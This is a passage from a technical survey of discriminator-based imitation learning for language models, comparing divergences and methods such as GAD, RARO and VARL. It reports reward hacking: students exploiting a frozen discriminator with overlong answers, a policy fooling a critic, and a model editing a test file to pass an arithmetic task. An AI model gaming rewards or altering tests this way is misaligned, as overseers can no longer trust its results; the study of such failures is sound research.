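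Orsini and colleagues trace most of FAIRL's poor performance to algorithms that reuse old data. A replay buffer can make the discriminator overestimate u for improved behaviour, which raises most rewards but lowers FAIRL's. If the true u is 0.5 and the discriminator estimates 5, FAIRL's reward falls from 0.35 to −8.05. Reusing old data can't explain all the results, because Ghasemipour and colleagues also used an algorithm that does this, and Chirra and colleagues used one that doesn't. Recording x while training FAIRL agents with different gradient penalties would show whether they fail once x rises above −1.

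## Do the same failures appear when language models imitate demonstrations?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it too follows a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. An episode is one response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The demonstrations are responses from people or from a stronger model.

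For a language model, stalling means writing too much and quitting means stopping too soon. Language models sometimes pad their answers to raise a learned reward, but usually for a different reason than robots stall. A robot receives the reward's constant at every step, but the discriminators described below give one score to the finished response, so a constant adds as much to a short answer as to a long one. Most of these methods also train with GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each, removing the constant. Extra length then raises the reward only if the discriminator gives longer text a higher score.

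### What fine-tuning minimises, and what a discriminator changes

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on demonstrations, is behavioural cloning. The model learns to predict each token of a recorded response from the text before it. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that this training minimises forward KL between the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over complete responses. This is Ke and colleagues' result for trajectories applied to text. If the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by 0.001 per token, the forward KL over 500-token responses is 0.5.

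Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so computing it requires the probability that the demonstrator would have written each one. That probability is unknown, so Sun and van der Schaar train a discriminator on complete responses and use AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D). They describe fine-tuning as mass-covering and the adversarial version as mode-seeking.

As with robots, the direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model, the data or the training is inadequate, and a model may keep producing one style because it never samples another.

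*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy example. The teacher's distribution over ten possible outputs has several peaks, and the student's is restricted to a single bell curve. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the outputs, while training against a discriminator concentrated it on peaks the student could reach.

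### A frozen discriminator and runaway length

Ye and colleagues then applied their method, GAD, to real models. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which supplied only text, and the students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the discriminator to score the teacher's response to each prompt higher than the student's. Its raw score for the student's response is the reward.

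GAD uses the reverse-KL reward, although its loss compares pairs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal discriminator's score is log u plus a constant for each prompt, and GRPO removes that constant. An ordinary classifier's raw score also estimates log u. Yet when Ye and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with a classifier's loss, the smallest Qwen student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9, compared with 47.5 for fine-tuning. Both versions use the same divergence, so the difference must come from how well the discriminator trained.

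In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fine-tuned student's outputs, froze it, and continued training the student with the discriminator's score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, they saw no sign of such exploitation over thousands of steps.

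The paper's length figures make this conclusion look too strong. On the main test set, the teacher averaged 329 tokens per answer. The largest student averaged 322 before training and 439 after GAD, and all five students ended up 13% to 33% longer than the teacher. With an optimal discriminator, any length that the student overuses has u below 1 and so receives less reward. Updating the discriminator therefore stopped the runaway growth in length but left a smaller excess.

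Part of that excess may come from how the researchers chose their models. They kept the version that a GPT-4o judge scored highest, as long as its responses were an acceptable length, and such judges may favour longer answers. Human raters preferred GAD's answers to those of the fine-tuned models in most comparisons, so the extra text was probably not just padding.

GRPO may make small discriminator errors more harmful when the student already resembles the teacher. As used in GAD, GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so scores that differ by 0.01 can produce the same update as scores that differ by 10. The updates therefore don't shrink as the student improves, even though the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

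### Why the discriminator needs a memory

A discriminator that trains only on the policy's latest responses can lose the ability to detect tricks the policy used earlier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports this problem in RARO, a method that trains models to reason using expert answers instead of a program that checks correctness. The discriminator is a language model, called the critic, that reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer and a smaller reward for a tie.

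Cai and colleagues derive their approach from maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. But in the simpler version they start from, the critic labels one answer at a time and gets a point for each correct label, so the best critic labels an answer "expert" whenever u is above 1. The policy gets a reward of 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest, which is total variation's reward. This is compatible with the maximum likelihood derivation, which covers only policies that best respond to a reward between 0 and 1 while staying near the starting model.

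With the pairwise critic, the policy's reward depends on how often its answer has a higher u than the expert's. This reward is also bounded, and the tie option makes it less noisy when the policy nearly matches the expert. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, the critic does best by declaring one whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%.

The policy still learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic. Cai and colleagues then drew half of the critic's training examples from a buffer of all past answers. On mathematics problems, their smallest model solved 41.3% with the buffer and 35.4% without it, compared with 35.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions updated the critic, so updating it on current answers alone was not enough. Even with the buffer, rewards oscillated on a poetry-writing task.

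Ma and colleagues made a similar change to GAD, taking half of each discriminator batch from a pool of recent comparisons. Three language-model judges preferred the resulting students to GAD's on all four test sets, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once, compared with six times for GAD.

Training the discriminator on a pool of past student responses also biases the reward, as it does for robots. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student now does the same, but its past responses were evenly split. If half of the discriminator's student examples are old, 65% of them show A. The best discriminator then scores A 0.77 higher than B instead of scoring them equally, so the student learns to give A more than 80% of the time. The pool covers only about 16 steps,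 so this error should be short-lived.

### Requiring the answer to be correct

Many tasks come with a test of correctness, such as running a program, but the test ignores how the model reached its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a test with imitation. Their method, VARL, gives a failing answer 0 and a passing answer g(D), where g is a formula they choose. The expected reward is therefore

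α × A,

where α is the pass rate and A is the average of g(D) over the passing answers. (The paper writes A as an average over all answers, but the formula holds only for passing ones. The discriminator trains on passing answers too.)

This has the same form as a robot's return, which is episode length times average reward. If A is negative, each additional passing answer lowers the total. Suppose the reward is log u, the pass rate is 50% and the passing answers have a reverse KL of 0.4. The expected reward is then −0.2, and it falls to −0.32 if the pass rate rises to 80%. A model that failed every test would earn 0. The model could also improve its reward by making its passing answers more human, but failing is easier to learn, just as falling over is easier for a robot than walking. GRPO doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the same average from passing and failing answers.

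Damani and colleagues therefore want A to be positive and each reward to be bounded. They compare four formulas and choose the simplest, g(D) = D. For each formula, the table lists the divergence the paper assigns to it and the divergence that a small policy step reduces when the discriminator is optimal and held fixed.

| Reward for a passing answer | Range of the average A | Divergence named in the paper | Divergence a policy step lowers |
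|---|---|---|---|
| log u | 0 or below | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| log(1 + u) | 0 to 0.69 | One-sided Jensen–Shannon | Jensen–Shannon |
| √u | 0 to 1 | Squared Hellinger | Squared Hellinger |
| D = u/(1 + u) | 0 to 0.5 | Vincze–Le Cam | KL(expert \|\| mixture) |

The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)² / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where the two distributions now cover features of the answers. The average of D is ½ minus a quarter of this divergence but, as with FAIRL, the average doesn't determine what the policy learns from a fixed discriminator. The formula u f′(u) − f(u) gives u/(1 + u), which is D, when f(u) = u log(2u/(1 + u)). This f defines the KL divergence from the expert to the equal mixture of expert and policy, one of the two terms that Jensen–Shannon averages. For the policy to minimize the Vincze–Le Cam divergence instead, the reward would have to be D², up to scale and an added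 constant.

The mistake is much less serious than FAIRL's. D always rises with u, so training on it still lowers a valid divergence, but one that weights mismatches differently. When a small share δ of the answers is misplaced, Vincze–Le Cam is about δ whether the model gives answers unlike any demonstration or leaves out demonstrated behaviour. The divergence that VARL lowers is about 0.5δ in the first case and 0.19δ in the second. Relative to omissions, VARL therefore discourages unfamiliar answers more strongly than Vincze–Le Cam would.

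The constant in g acts as a coefficient that balances the two signals, although Damani and colleagues say that multiplying the signals avoids the need for one. A passing reward of 10 + D lowers the same divergence when the pass rate is fixed, but it makes style almost irrelevant compared with passing. If the constant is zero, a passing answer that the discriminator confidently rejects gets almost no reward, which is important when the test can be cheated.

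### What VARL achieved

In the first experiment, a model was trained to repair Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. Training on the tests alone made the model rewrite whole functions, although it was instructed not to in the prompt. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits close in size to human ones. Training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy, evidently because the discriminator could detect a rewritten program more easily than an incorrect one.

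In the second, a language-model judge compared the model's stories with human ones. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL reduced this loss of variety by staying closer to the human mix of tones.

The third experiment tested directly for cheating. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with the test file unchanged, but it could pass by editing that file. Training on the test result alone led it to abandon the puzzle and edit the file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the discriminator learning to recognise it.

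Matching the demonstrations can't fully explain this result, because 10% of them also cheated. When 1% of all answers cheat and 60% are honest solutions, about 1.6% of the passing answers cheat. An optimal discriminator that distinguished only cheating from honest answers would assign D = 0.86 to a cheating answer and 0.48 to an honest one, which would encourage more cheating. Perhaps the model's edits to the test looked different from those in the demonstrations, or cheating had become too rare for the model to learn from its higher reward. The result shows that VARL worked in this task, but not that a discriminator will generally remove a fault that the demonstrations share.

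Damani and colleagues also tested adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. Adding worked about as well for program repair but worse on the puzzle, because a cheating answer kept its reward for passing even when the discriminator rejected it. Divergences also have a separate use as penalties that keep a model near its starting point. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties preserve more varied solutions than the usual reverse KL.

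### Choosing what the discriminator reads

VARL's discriminator compares summaries of the stories' plot, style and tone, which another language model writes. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on story length. The responses of the model being trained then swung between longer and shorter, and the judge's reward was lower. The discriminator kept training throughout, so updating it didn't prevent the problem here. VARL was also already using a memory of old answers and updating the discriminator only when its accuracy fell below 80%.

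One would expect these swings if length is the easiest difference for the discriminator to detect. If the model's stories are too short, longer ones get a higher reward, and the model may overshoot before the discriminator adjusts. GAD's discriminator also took full text as input but was much more stable, so the swings don't happen in every task.

Sun and van der Schaar warn of a similar problem when demonstrations and model outputs come from different sources, since a discriminator can tell them apart by wording or format. They instead train the discriminator to distinguish the initial model's outputs from those of the fine-tuned model. These outputs are more alike in wording and format, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations. But the discriminator is no longer trained directly on the demonstrations and can inherit the fine-tuned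 model's mistakes.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the reward further. Its method, PARED, learns a reward from demonstrations using only a small set of features that a person has chosen and can inspect. This makes it easier to see what the model is rewarded for. However, as with moment matching for robots, the learned reward can't penalise a difference that the features leave out. For instance, if summaries of stories omit length, a discriminator given only those summaries can't directly penalise the stories for getting longer.
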